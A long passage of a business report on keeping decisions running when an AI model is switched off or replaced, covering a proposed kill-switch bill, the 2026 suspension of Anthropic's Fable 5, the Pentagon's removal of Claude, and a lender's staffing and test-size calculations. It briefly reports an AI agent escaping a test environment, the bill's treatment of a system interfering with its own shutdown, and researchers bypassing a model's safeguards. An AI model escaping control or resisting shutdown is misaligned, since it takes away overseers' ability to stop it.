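The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days after the bill became law to write rules. Companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. They would have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it.

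The bill asks the department to consider requiring graduated measures. A company could slow a system, disable one of its abilities, suspend it or shut it down. It could also move work that depends on the system to a backup or an earlier version. An earlier version is a good substitute if an update caused the fault, but not if both versions have the fault. The department would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

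If the department found that a serious incident had occurred, it could, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, order the company to act. Serious incidents include interference with a shutdown and unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, tell users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. The department would then check compliance itself, for example by inspecting the site.

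A company that broke the rules could be fined up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. For a company earning $500 million a year from the system, each day of the larger fine would equal about 15 days of that revenue. But a system earning more than $7.3 billion a year brings in over $20 million a day, so for the biggest developers a fine alone might cost less than complying. The government could also take them to court.

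Charles (2026), in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, objects that the bill would let the government shut down AI "on a whim". That is an exaggeration, because the bill requires a finding and consultation, but the safeguards are fairly weak. A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime, and the request would fail if the department didn't answer within five days. An appeals court could review the order later. The definition of a serious incident is also broad. It includes a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which might describe many ordinary malfunctions.

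The bill may also be too narrow to cover the Hugging Face breach that prompted it. It excludes incidents during structured testing, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. Lawyers could argue that the test ended when the agent escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming (testing by simulated attack) as taking place in a controlled environment. The revenue requirement is harder to get around, because an unreleased model has no customers.

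Lieu's office says the bill also responds to a second case, in which the Commerce Department used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models because of their hacking abilities. But the bill doesn't count a dangerous ability as a serious incident, so the emergency power would not clearly apply there either. The department could use that power only after finding that something had already happened, whereas the stopping rule would often favour acting on a modest probability.

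Supporters argue that reliable shutdown mechanisms would help the industry. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, which backs the bill, expects developers who can shut down their agents to release them faster and sell them for riskier work. This seems plausible for customers who already want such a guarantee, but Beall gives no evidence of how many do.

Under the bill, a company that buys its AI from a covered developer would be more likely to lose service suddenly by government order, with no guarantee of advance notice. The bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee in late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu, the newly elected House Democratic caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

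## What does the company run on once the system is off?

After a company stops a model, it still has to make that day's decisions. A *fallback* is whatever makes those decisions until the model returns or the company replaces it. Anthropic's customers had to find a fallback on a Friday evening in June 2026.

### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted security partners. Amazon researchers then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. After learning of their report, the US government issued an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from both models.

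The directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It also applied to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, so it disabled both models for everyone but kept its other models available.

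Anthropic objected that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a presidential adviser, said the government had first asked Anthropic's chief executive to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the chief executive declined. Customers could not have predicted the shutdown by monitoring the model's work for them, because the dispute was about what other people might do with it.

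Willison's (2026) blog post *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* records the cut-off as it happened. He had read Anthropic's announcement by 9:01 p.m. and could still use Fable 5. He ran a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute, and it failed at 9:59 p.m. That gave him about an hour's notice, which was little use to anyone who wasn't reading the news that evening.

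Willison's script received an error message with an instruction to use Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. The State of AI, a trade publication, reports that running sessions failed but new requests quietly went to Opus 4.8. Both accounts may be right, since customers reached the model through different services. An error stops the work but alerts staff, while a silent switch keeps the work going without anyone having decided whether the older model is good enough for it.

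GitHub (2026) removed Fable 5 from all its Copilot coding tools and told customers that the other Claude models still worked. Some security companies had fewer options because they wanted the strongest model available. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes a letter from more than a hundred executives, at companies including Adobe and Zoom, who asked the government to lift its ban so that they could keep finding and fixing flaws. Some early testers, including Cisco, still had an older preview of Mythos (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*).

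Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, a figure from Bove (2026), *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on Anthropic's own services on 1 July, 19 days after the directive. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's clouds waited a little longer.

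Fable 5 behaved differently when it returned. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, but the filter also stopped harmless coding requests more often and sent them to Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that users complained of tighter restrictions on coding and of blocked answers to basic biology questions. A company that put Fable 5 straight back into use would have been running a system it had not tested. Companies also had to keep their fallbacks ready, because the Commerce Secretary said he could reimpose the controls (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

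The damage was probably small. *Total Recall*, a note from the research firm Forrester, reasons that few companies had built a three-day-old model into their products. But use was growing quickly. Vercel runs a gateway that passes companies' requests to many AI models, and its *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) found that within four days Fable 5 was receiving 22 requests for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8. The episode is good evidence of how suddenly a model can disappear, but we can learn little from it about how a company would cope after relying on one for years.

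Few companies seem to have planned what they would run on if a system were switched off. *This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be* (Birchall, 2026) quotes Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, as saying that almost nobody had taken the possibility of an American cut-off seriously and that no alternative was ready.

### Which fallback survives which failure

Opus 4.8 was an easy fallback in June because the directive named only two models. It would have been useless if the government had barred customers from all of Anthropic's services.

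| Fallback | Failure it survives | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's previous model | A fault in the newest model, or a ban on it | An outage or ban affecting the whole supplier |
| A second supplier | The loss of the first supplier | A shared cloud host, or a rule covering both |
| A model run in-house | The loss of every outside supplier | Broken hardware, or no staff who can run it |
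| Simple rules | The loss of every AI model | Unusual cases, or missing data |
| Manual work | The loss of the software that makes or supports decisions | Too many cases, or staff who have lost the skill |
| Postponing decisions | Any failure, for a while | Deadlines and a growing backlog |

None of these fallbacks helps if it uses the same faulty input data as the original system. A backup model may also repeat the first one's mistakes, since models' errors are often correlated.

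*Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* (Messer, 2026) reports that the share of enterprises running three or more families of AI model rose from 68% to 81%. Some of these enterprises may still lack a working fallback. A company that uses one model for code, another for images and a third for customer service may have no substitute for any of them.

Two suppliers can also fail together. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok come from competing companies, but all three went down on the same day because they shared cloud infrastructure, according to The Business Index's *Why One Cloud Outage Could Take Down Every AI Company at Once* (2026). Governments can also restrict several suppliers at once. While Fable 5 was offline, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to selected partners at the government's request. Forrester suggests that American companies consider a foreign supplier as a backup, but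 warns that one would bring its own export controls and political risks.

A company can download an *open-weight* model, one whose developer publishes the files needed to run it, and run it on its own computers instead of depending on a supplier's service. A supplier can't remotely disable that copy. The company has to pay for the hardware and employ people to operate it. That expense makes sense for a bank's fraud checks but probably not for a small lender's summaries.

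A company has to find every program that uses the model before it can switch to another. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advises checking for alternative model names and for software that automatically adopts the newest version. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the firm also warns that a substitute may need its own testing and legal review, for instance if a customer's contract restricts where its data can go. A company should do this testing and review beforehand, because a three-week review would have lasted longer than the June suspension.

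Forrester recommends putting a layer of software between a company's programs and its AI suppliers, so that staff can redirect requests in one place. Switching then takes minutes, but models respond differently to the same instructions, so someone still has to adapt the instructions and test them on the new model.

The research firm Gartner advises companies to choose a fallback for each task rather than accept whatever the supplier switches them to. Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* recommends pausing work that can't tolerate lower quality or different behaviour. Gartner says people may have to take back work for which only the strongest model was good enough.

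### When everyone moves at once

A fallback that works for one company may be overloaded if thousands of companies switch to it on the same evening. The most popular model is the hardest to back up because it has the most traffic to move. On Vercel's gateway, moving every Fable 5 request to Opus 4.8 would have raised Opus 4.8's load by 22%. Moving every Opus 4.8 request to Fable 5 would have raised Fable 5's load to more than five times its previous level.

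It is unclear where Fable 5's customers went. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, argues that many moved to GLM, a Chinese family of open-weight models, citing traffic on OpenRouter, another gateway. Anthropic's share of that traffic fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable 5's release to 17.6% two weeks later, while GLM's rose from zero to 6.7%.

This is weak evidence that users rushed to one alternative. GLM's developer released a much-improved version four days after the suspension, which would have attracted users anyway. Anthropic's share had been only 19.1% before Fable 5 came out, so most of the fall could be the loss of what Fable 5 had briefly added. The post's daily figures also imply that GLM already had between 1% and 2% of the traffic, not zero.

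A company that needs a lot of computing power can pay its second supplier to reserve some. It should also send that supplier a little real work every week, so that it finds out about an expired password or a low usage limit before an emergency.

### How many people manual work takes

The fictional example lender's two reviewers take 20 minutes to decide each application from the language model's summary, so they finish the day's 40 with some time to spare. Without the summaries, they have to read the full files, which takes two hours each:

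**reviewers needed = 40 files × 2 hours / 8 hours per day = 10**

The lender receives 40 files a day, and its two reviewers can finish only eight of them by hand. The other 32 wait, so after ten working days the backlog is 320.

The backlog also lasts much longer than the outage. Once the summaries return, two reviewers can handle up to 48 files a day, eight more than arrive, so they need 40 working days to clear the 320-file backlog. If each worked two extra hours a day, they could cut that to 16 days.

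The lender would do better to train people in other departments to help for a week or two than to employ eight spare reviewers, who would cost $480,000 a year at $60,000 each. If a quarter of the 320 waiting applicants went to another lender during a ten-day outage, and each would have brought in $600 of profit, the lender would lose $48,000. It would need ten such outages a year to justify the extra staff.

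Even a mediocre backup model would greatly reduce the problem. If its worse summaries meant reviewers needed 30 minutes per file, two people could handle 32 files a day, and a third could cover the rest.

The lender could also use a simple written rule to approve or refuse straightforward applications, based on income, debts and missed payments. Suppose its two reviewers could settle 20 files a day this way, spending 15 minutes checking each. That would take five hours, leaving them 11 hours between them to read five more files in full. They would finish 25 files a day instead of eight. If the rule led to five more mistakes per 100 decisions than a full review, the lender would make one extra wrong decision a day, costing $2,000.

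### Deciding what can wait

The figure of ten reviewers is based on answering every application the same day. Suppose the lender instead sorts applications by how long they can wait and has only two reviewers working by hand.

| Type of application | Files per day | Longest acceptable wait | Reviewers needed once these files fall due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent, such as a car repair needed for work | 6 | Same day | 2 |
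| Ordinary | 14 | 10 working days | 5 |
| No hurry, such as a loan for next year's building work | 20 | 20 working days | 10 |

The last column counts the files in that row and the rows above it. Two reviewers are enough for the first two weeks, because they can finish the six urgent files and two others each day. The lender needs five for the next two weeks and ten after that, so it has two weeks to find the first three extra reviewers instead of needing all eight on the first morning.

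If the summaries came back after ten working days, the lender could meet every deadline with its usual staff, provided it always worked on the file with the nearest deadline first. If the outage lasted 12 weekdays, as the Fable 5 suspension did, about four files would be late by the last day.

Sorting applications doesn't shrink the backlog, and some applicants will leave even if the lender considers their wait acceptable. Telling them when to expect an answer may keep a few. Staff should set the categories in advance. Otherwise, the applicants who complain most during an outage will go first.

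The lender should rank its other work in the same way. Gartner suggests ranking affected processes by how critical they are, how much they do without human involvement, whether their effects can be reversed and how much they depend on the model. A process should also rank higher if postponing it has consequences of its own. A loan application can wait, but if nobody checks a fraud alert, either a suspicious payment goes through or a customer's money stays blocked.

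### When people lose the skill

The estimate of ten people is based on reviewers still being able to assess a full file in two hours. If years of reading summaries have slowed them to three hours, the lender needs 15. They may also make more mistakes, which the estimate doesn't cover.

The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool to point out possible growths (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025).

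The centres used the tool on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The fall of 6 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance alone, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. But the study was observational, and the centres also got busier. Their total rose from 795 colonoscopies to 1,382, including 734 done with AI, so tired or hurried doctors might have missed more. The patients in the two periods may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for.

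The results with AI are another reason for doubt. Doctors using the tool found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% without it before it was introduced. Trials have generally found that such tools raise detection, so something besides lost skill may have lowered it in both groups, although the difference is small enough to be chance.

Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have become less attentive on days without the tool, which a reminder might fix more easily than retraining. The study doesn't show which explanation is right, and its 6-point drop doesn't indicate how much a loan reviewer would lose. But it is a good reason for companies to measure how well their own staff perform without a model, starting before they introduce one.

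### Practising without the system

The obvious remedy is regular practice, and the example lender has time for some. Its two reviewers have 160 spare minutes a day between them, and reading a file in full takes 100 minutes longer than reading its summary. Between them, they could read one full file a day without overtime, which is about 125 files each per year.

That may not be enough. The Polish doctors did nearly half their colonoscopies without AI after the tool arrived, and their unaided detection rate still fell. If lost skill was the cause, even frequent practice didn't prevent it. The lender should therefore record how long each practice file takes and check the files for errors, for example by having a second person review some of them. If reading a full file now takes three hours instead of two, the emergency plan should allow for three.

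New reviewers need more practice than experienced ones. The lender could have them work only from full files for their first few months, so they learn what a summary might leave out. They would be slow and expensive during that time, but they would become the most able to help in an outage.

The lender also needs drills, because practice on single files doesn't test whether the whole department can cope. If it turned the summaries off for one day, its two reviewers would finish about eight files, and the 32 left over would take four normal days to clear. It could try this twice a year, with the urgent files sorted first and a manager ready to restore the summaries if an applicant would otherwise suffer.

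A drill may reveal that reviewers no longer have permission to open the original documents, that the only person who knows the old approval rules has retired, or that another program, such as one that writes letters to applicants, needs the summary to run. Reading the fallback plan would probably not uncover these problems, because its writer assumed that everything worked.

One-day drills make manual work look easier than it is. Staff can put off difficult files until the next day, work through lunch and borrow a colleague for the afternoon, but they couldn't keep that up for 12 days. Every year or two, the lender could run a week-long drill in which staff review a quarter of its applications by hand. Each day, 10 files by hand would take 20 hours and the other 30 would take 10 hours with summaries, so the lender would need four reviewers instead of two. The two borrowed reviewers would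 also get their practice during the drill.

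## How is a model or data source replaced for good?

A fallback only has to last until the old system returns. Sometimes the old system never returns, because the supplier has withdrawn it, a government has banned it or the company has found something better. *Replacement* means permanently moving a system's work to another model, source or process. It needs more care than a fallback because a small flaw that hardly matters for two weeks can be expensive over five years.

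### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

The best-documented forced replacement of an AI model took place in the US military in 2026. Anthropic's Claude had been the first advanced language model on the military's classified networks, and for over a year it was the only one publicly known to run there. Staff used it to summarize large amounts of intelligence. It was also part of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for intelligence analysis and targeting.

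In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic* (Ma, 2026) quotes the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, promising "a seamless transition". Hegseth also declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred military contractors from using its products.

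Anthropic sued, and Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, reports that a judge in San Francisco ruled for the company in the summer, while an appeals court in Washington ruled 2 to 1 for the Pentagon in a parallel case in September. The full appeals court had not decided by 20 November whether to rehear that case, according to Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

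Estimates of how long the removal would take varied widely. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes a source close to Palantir as saying it was "simple to swap out the models". The slow parts were everything built around Claude and the security reviews that each replacement had to pass. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI chief expected to need more than a month just to start moving operations in Iran off Anthropic's products.

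Contractors were less optimistic. In a Reuters report carried by Air Force Times, one said that recertifying systems for military use could take months. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. Some staff were also stalling and still using Claude to build automated workflows. An official at another federal agency planned to delay, hoping the two sides would settle.

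The deadline also moved, from 2 September to 29 September. Breaking Defense (2026) found that a memo of 6 March gave the department 180 days, and that a nearly identical memo of 2 April restarted the count.

On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said about 90% of the work had moved to other models and that the Maven work had moved "months ago". *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that, whatever the merits of the dispute, it was a mistake for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model".

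The BBC then reported that an official had said on 5 October that the department no longer used Anthropic's products. But its other sources, mostly anonymous former officials and contractors, said the military had used Claude until late September, including for operations against Iran. Genbeta's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a Spanish account of the BBC's report, adds that Claude was still inside Maven more than a month after Hegseth's original deadline, which contradicts Michael's account. Both accounts could be partly true if most Maven tasks moved off Claude early and a few did not, but nobody has published the usage records needed to settle this.

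It isn't clear that the removal was late. Genbeta notes that nobody explained the overrun past August, but the April memo accounts for most of it, and the official's statement came only six days after the revised deadline. That statement came 220 days, a little over seven months, after Trump's order. This is much faster than Saunders's estimate, although he was talking about entire new systems, and in Maven the new models went into software the military already had.

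It is harder to judge how well the replacements work. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, reports that Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said the change had no operational impact. Sankar has an interest in saying so, because Palantir sells Maven and he credits the company's commercial growth to letting customers switch models. The department now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight ones. Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. Months earlier, a contractor had complained to Reuters that Grok often gave different answers to the same question, and an official had said that some staff were back to searching data in Excel. These are impressions from different dates, perhaps of different model versions, and they can't replace error rates and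 task times from before and after the change.

A replacement can also disappoint users for reasons unrelated to the model. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that on 31 August the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, its portal for unclassified work, which already offered Google's Gemini. One official said work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with Claude. The official blamed the portal, which could not run agents or connect to an inbox.

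### Finding everything that depends on the old system

The Pentagon's experience suggests that a company should start by listing what would break. The inventory of decisions and models gives it a head start, but for a replacement it also needs to list the following:

- prompts, which staff have usually adjusted to one model's habits
- agents and automated workflows built on the model
- programs that store its outputs or expect them in a certain format
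- contractors and suppliers that use it on the company's behalf
- what employees have learned about when to trust it

Maven contained prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and one of Reuters's sources said that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Workflows that call the model at every step stop working when it is removed, so they are more of a problem than ordinary code written with such a tool, which keeps running.

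Contractors' compliance is difficult to check. The Pentagon gave its contracting officers 30 days to notify contractors, who then had to certify that they had complied. The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reports a warning that contractors might struggle to prove that their software contained no open-source code from Anthropic. A company replacing a model or data source should therefore say exactly what it wants removed. If it only needs to stop depending on a supplier's service, code that runs without that service can stay.

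Staff learn to check for a model's particular mistakes, and a software inventory won't list those habits. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that she worried about automation bias early in the transition, because people would check for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. At the fictional example lender, underwriters might always check the pay figure because they know the old summaries confuse pay before tax with pay after tax. If the new model gets pay right but leaves out other people's claims on the applicant's income, the underwriters will waste time checking pay and miss the omission. The lender should ask its underwriters to write down the faults they watch for, then look for the new model's faults during testing and teach those instead.

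### Setting the test before seeing the results

The next step is to collect real cases to compare the two systems on. For the example lender's summaries, these would be recent applications of every common type, plus some extra files that the old model got wrong. Staff should use separate cases to adjust the prompts. If they keep adjusting the prompts on the test cases, the new model will do better on those cases than on next month's applications.

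The lender should also decide what counts as good enough before anyone sees the results, because after months of work people tend to find reasons to accept a disappointing one. The lender could require that the error rate be no more than two percentage points worse, that no summary name the wrong applicant, and that each summary take at most a minute to produce.

Replacing a model can change decisions in ways that matter but don't show up in the error rate. For example, GPT-4 Turbo's pension portfolios were riskier than GPT-4o's, so a company that moved from one to the other would change how much risk its customers took, even if neither model gave bad advice. The lender should therefore also compare how often each model gives each answer, such as how many applicants it describes as risky, and ask someone to approve any large shift.

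### How many cases the test needs

Suppose a summary is wrong if it omits or misstates a fact that should have affected the decision, and that the old model makes such an error in about 5% of files. The lender wants evidence that the new model is not more than two points worse. It accepts a 5% chance of passing a model that is exactly two points worse, and wants an 80% chance of passing one that is just as good as the old model. If it tests each model on a separate sample of files, it needs:

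**cases per model = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.95) / 0.02² ≈ 1,470**

1.645 and 0.842 are the bell-curve values for the 5% and the 80%. Each 0.05 × 0.95 is the variance of one model's result on a single file, where an error counts as 1 and a correct summary as 0. The 0.02 is the two-point margin.

At 40 applications a day, 1,470 files take 37 working days to arrive. That assumes the old model's results come from files already in the lender's records. If the lender instead divided its new applications between the two models, it would need 2,940 files and 74 working days.

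A stricter margin requires many more files because the formula divides by the square of the margin. Showing that the new model is at most one point worse would take about 5,900 files per model, or 147 days. The margin should therefore depend on what an error costs. If one bad summary in ten led to a wrong decision, a model two points worse would cause 20 more wrong decisions among 10,000 applications a year, at a total cost of $40,000.

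Running both models on the same files takes fewer cases. With separate samples, one model may happen to get more of the difficult files, and the test has to be large enough to rule out that kind of luck. With shared files, both models face the same difficulties, so only the files that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison:

**cases = (1.645 + 0.842)² × share of files on which exactly one model is wrong / 0.02²**

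Even if the two models' errors were independent, running both on the same 1,470 files would give as precise a comparison as running each on a separate set of 1,470, or 2,940 in total. Correlated errors reduce the number of files needed further, although they also make each model a poor check on the other. If each model is wrong on 5% of files and both are wrong on the same 3%, exactly one is wrong on 4% (2% each). The lender then needs about 620 files, which arrive in 16 working days.

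Shared files also save reading time, which would otherwise be the greater obstacle. Reading a file in full takes two hours, so judging 2,940 separate summaries would take 5,880 hours. With shared files, a reviewer can compare the two summaries and open the full file only where they disagree about something important. If each comparison takes ten minutes and one pair in ten requires a full reading, 620 pairs take about 230 hours. This measures only how the models differ, so the lender should still read some files where the summaries agree, since both may have missed the same fact.

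Neither design is good at detecting rare but serious mistakes. If the new model makes no serious mistake in 620 files, its true rate of serious mistakes could still be almost 0.5%, or nearly 50 a year. The lender should add test files designed to provoke any errors it can't tolerate at that rate.

### Running both systems, then moving the work

A *parallel run* is a period in which the old and new systems process the same cases but only one system's output is used. The lender's 16 days of comparison can serve as its parallel run, with underwriters seeing only the old model's summaries. The lender pays for both models during that time, but the new one can't harm an applicant.

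It also can't affect the underwriters, which is the main limitation. Underwriters may trust the new summaries more because they read better, or take longer over them because the facts come in a different order. The lender can find out whether this happens only by using the new model for some real work.

The company could start with a random tenth of applications, then move to half and finally all of them. The same approach would suit its credit score, where more is at stake. Assuming the usual flip rate of 35%, a fault in a new score that went unnoticed for ten working days would create an exposure of $280,000 if the score were used on every application, or $28,000 if it were used on a tenth.

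The Pentagon's memo told officials to remove Claude first from systems for critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and missile defence. According to CBS News, the Pentagon's chief information officer could exempt mission-critical activities, which might otherwise have lost a tool before a substitute was ready. Starting with critical systems makes sense if the old model itself is the danger. A company replacing a model because it is old or expensive should instead start with work where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, so that it learns the new model's faults there.

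At each stage the lender needs a way to return to the old system and a rule for when to do so. Suppose it checks 100 of the new summaries. If the true error rate is 5%, it will find ten or more bad ones only about 3% of the time, so finding ten would be a reasonable signal to return to the old model and investigate. Returning works only if the old system can read records made since the change, so staff should test the switch back once before they need it.

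Keeping the option to return to the old system can also slow its replacement. Reuters found contractors debating whether to switch fully to another supplier or to remove Claude in a way that would allow a quick return. A company should set a date for removing the old system unless someone makes a case for keeping it. Without that deadline, it may maintain both systems for years.

### Retiring the old system

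Before deleting anything, the company should block all access to the old system for about a week and see what breaks, because a monthly report or a forgotten spreadsheet may still use it. A longer block is safer if some work happens only once a quarter. The company should also count the requests reaching the old system each day. That count would have been enough to answer the question about Claude and Maven.

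The company can then cancel the accounts and passwords, remove the old code and stop other programs from using stored outputs. Knight Capital left its unused Power Peg code on its servers for nine years before a reused setting reactivated it. The supplier should return the company's data and confirm in writing that it has deleted its copies.

The lender has to keep some records, because an applicant may complain next year about a refusal. It should move its decision logs to an archive that no live program can read.

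### LIBOR

Replacing a data source can take much longer than replacing a model, because other people's contracts may refer to it. The largest example is LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate. Every working day, a panel of large banks estimated what they would pay to borrow from one another, in five currencies and for seven periods of up to a year. Lenders around the world used the results to set interest on mortgages, company loans and *derivatives*, contracts whose payments depend on something else, such as an interest rate. The dollar version alone determined payments on contracts with a face value of roughly $200 trillion. Most were derivatives, whose payments are far smaller than their face value.

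From 2012, regulators fined several banks for submitting false estimates for LIBOR. Honest estimates were also a problem because banks had largely stopped making the loans that LIBOR was supposed to measure. In July 2017, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority said that after 2021 it would no longer persuade or compel banks to submit estimates.

LIBOR ended in stages. Of its 35 rates, 24 stopped at the end of 2021, and the main dollar rates lost their panel of banks on 30 June 2023. The regulator had some rates published in a "synthetic" form, calculated by formula, to give holders of old contracts more time. The last of these ended on 30 September 2024, more than seven years after the 2017 announcement.

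Many contracts had a *fallback clause*, which says what to use if a rate is unavailable, but lawyers had often written these clauses for a rate that was missing for a day. Some required the parties to ask banks for quotes, which the banks had no duty to give. Others applied the last published rate, which would have fixed a variable-rate loan at about 5.5% for the rest of its life. A company's fallback plan for a model can have the same defect if its author planned only for a short outage.

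The main replacement for dollar LIBOR was SOFR, a rate based on actual overnight loans secured by US government debt. Because those loans are safer than unsecured loans between banks, SOFR was usually lower than LIBOR. Switching to SOFR alone would have moved money from lenders to borrowers, so the standard terms added the median difference between the two rates over five years to SOFR. For three-month LIBOR, this was about 0.26 percentage points. On a $10 million loan, leaving it out would have cost the lender about $26,000 a year.

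The derivatives industry's trade body, ISDA, wrote a standard amendment that took effect in January 2021. When two companies had both signed up to it, it updated all the covered contracts between them, so they didn't have to negotiate each one. For contracts under US law that had no workable fallback, Congress passed an act in March 2022 that automatically put in a SOFR-based rate. A company can't expect similar legislation if a credit bureau it relies on closes.

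Article 28 of the EU Benchmarks Regulation requires banks and other supervised companies that use a benchmark covered by the law to keep robust written plans for what they would do if the benchmark changed materially or ended. The plans must name an alternative where feasible and appropriate, and the companies' contracts with clients must reflect the plans. Regulators also require banks to have exit plans for important suppliers.

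A company that changes its credit bureau faces a small version of the SOFR adjustment, because a score of 620 from one bureau may not mean the same as 620 from another. The example lender could buy both scores for the same applicants during a parallel run. If 58% of them score at least 620 with the old bureau and 58% score at least 641 with the new one, 641 is a sensible first cut-off. It would keep the approval rate about the same, but different people would get the loans, so the lender should still check the new score against repayment records. It should also search its contracts for references to the old score. If the bank that funds its loans requires borrowers to average 660 on a named bureau's scale, the lender can't change bureaus until the bank agrees.

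### When the supplier retires a model

Most AI model replacements will be less dramatic than the Pentagon's. Developers routinely withdraw old models because keeping them available uses computers that could run newer ones.

Notice periods for AI models have been short compared with LIBOR's. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models. In April 2025, OpenAI gave developers three months' notice that it would withdraw the GPT-4.5 preview. Google set a retirement date for Gemini 2.5 Pro on its cloud service about a year after the model's release in June 2025. Consumer products can change faster. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it immediately removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu, then restored it for paying users after they complained.

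Sixty days may not be enough even for a small company. Suppose the example lender needs 10 working days to map what depends on its summaries, 16 to compare the models on shared files, 20 to move the work in stages and 10 in reserve. That comes to 56 working days, or about 78 calendar days. If it tested the models on separate samples of new applications, it would need about 160. The lender can save time by keeping its test files ready and trying each new model when it comes out, instead of waiting for a retirement notice.

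Models can also change without being retired. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o in ChatGPT excessively agreeable, and OpenAI began to reverse it three days later. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, although some of its expert testers had felt that something was off. Fable 5 also changed, with a stricter filter after its suspension. Tests on the earlier versions would not have revealed either change.

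Several contract terms can help:

| Term | What it gives the example lender |
|---|---|
| At least 90 days' notice of retirement | Time to finish its 78-day replacement |
| A fixed version that the supplier won't alter | Test results that stay valid |
| Access to the successor before the old model goes | A parallel run on the same files |
| The right to export prompts, logs and custom training data | Less to rebuild with another supplier |
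| Written confirmation of deletion | A clean end to the old arrangement |

A small customer may not get all of these. Notice and a fixed version matter most, because without them the lender can't be sure of finishing a test before the model disappears or changes. If the supplier won't give 90 days' notice, the lender could rent the same model through a cloud company that keeps it available longer, or run an open-weight model itself.

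Refunds are worth much less. If the summaries cost $2,000 a month, a full month's refund wouldn't cover two weeks' pay for one extra reviewer. A notice clause also doesn't protect the lender from a government order, as Anthropic's customers found in June 2026, so the lender still needs a fallback it can use the same day.

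## What do laws and regulators require?

A company can negotiate notice periods and deletion with its supplier, but some duties apply whatever the contract says. Many laws on automated decisions cover a model only if it has enough influence on the decision, so whether a company has duties under these laws depends on how they define influence.

### When a score counts as the decision

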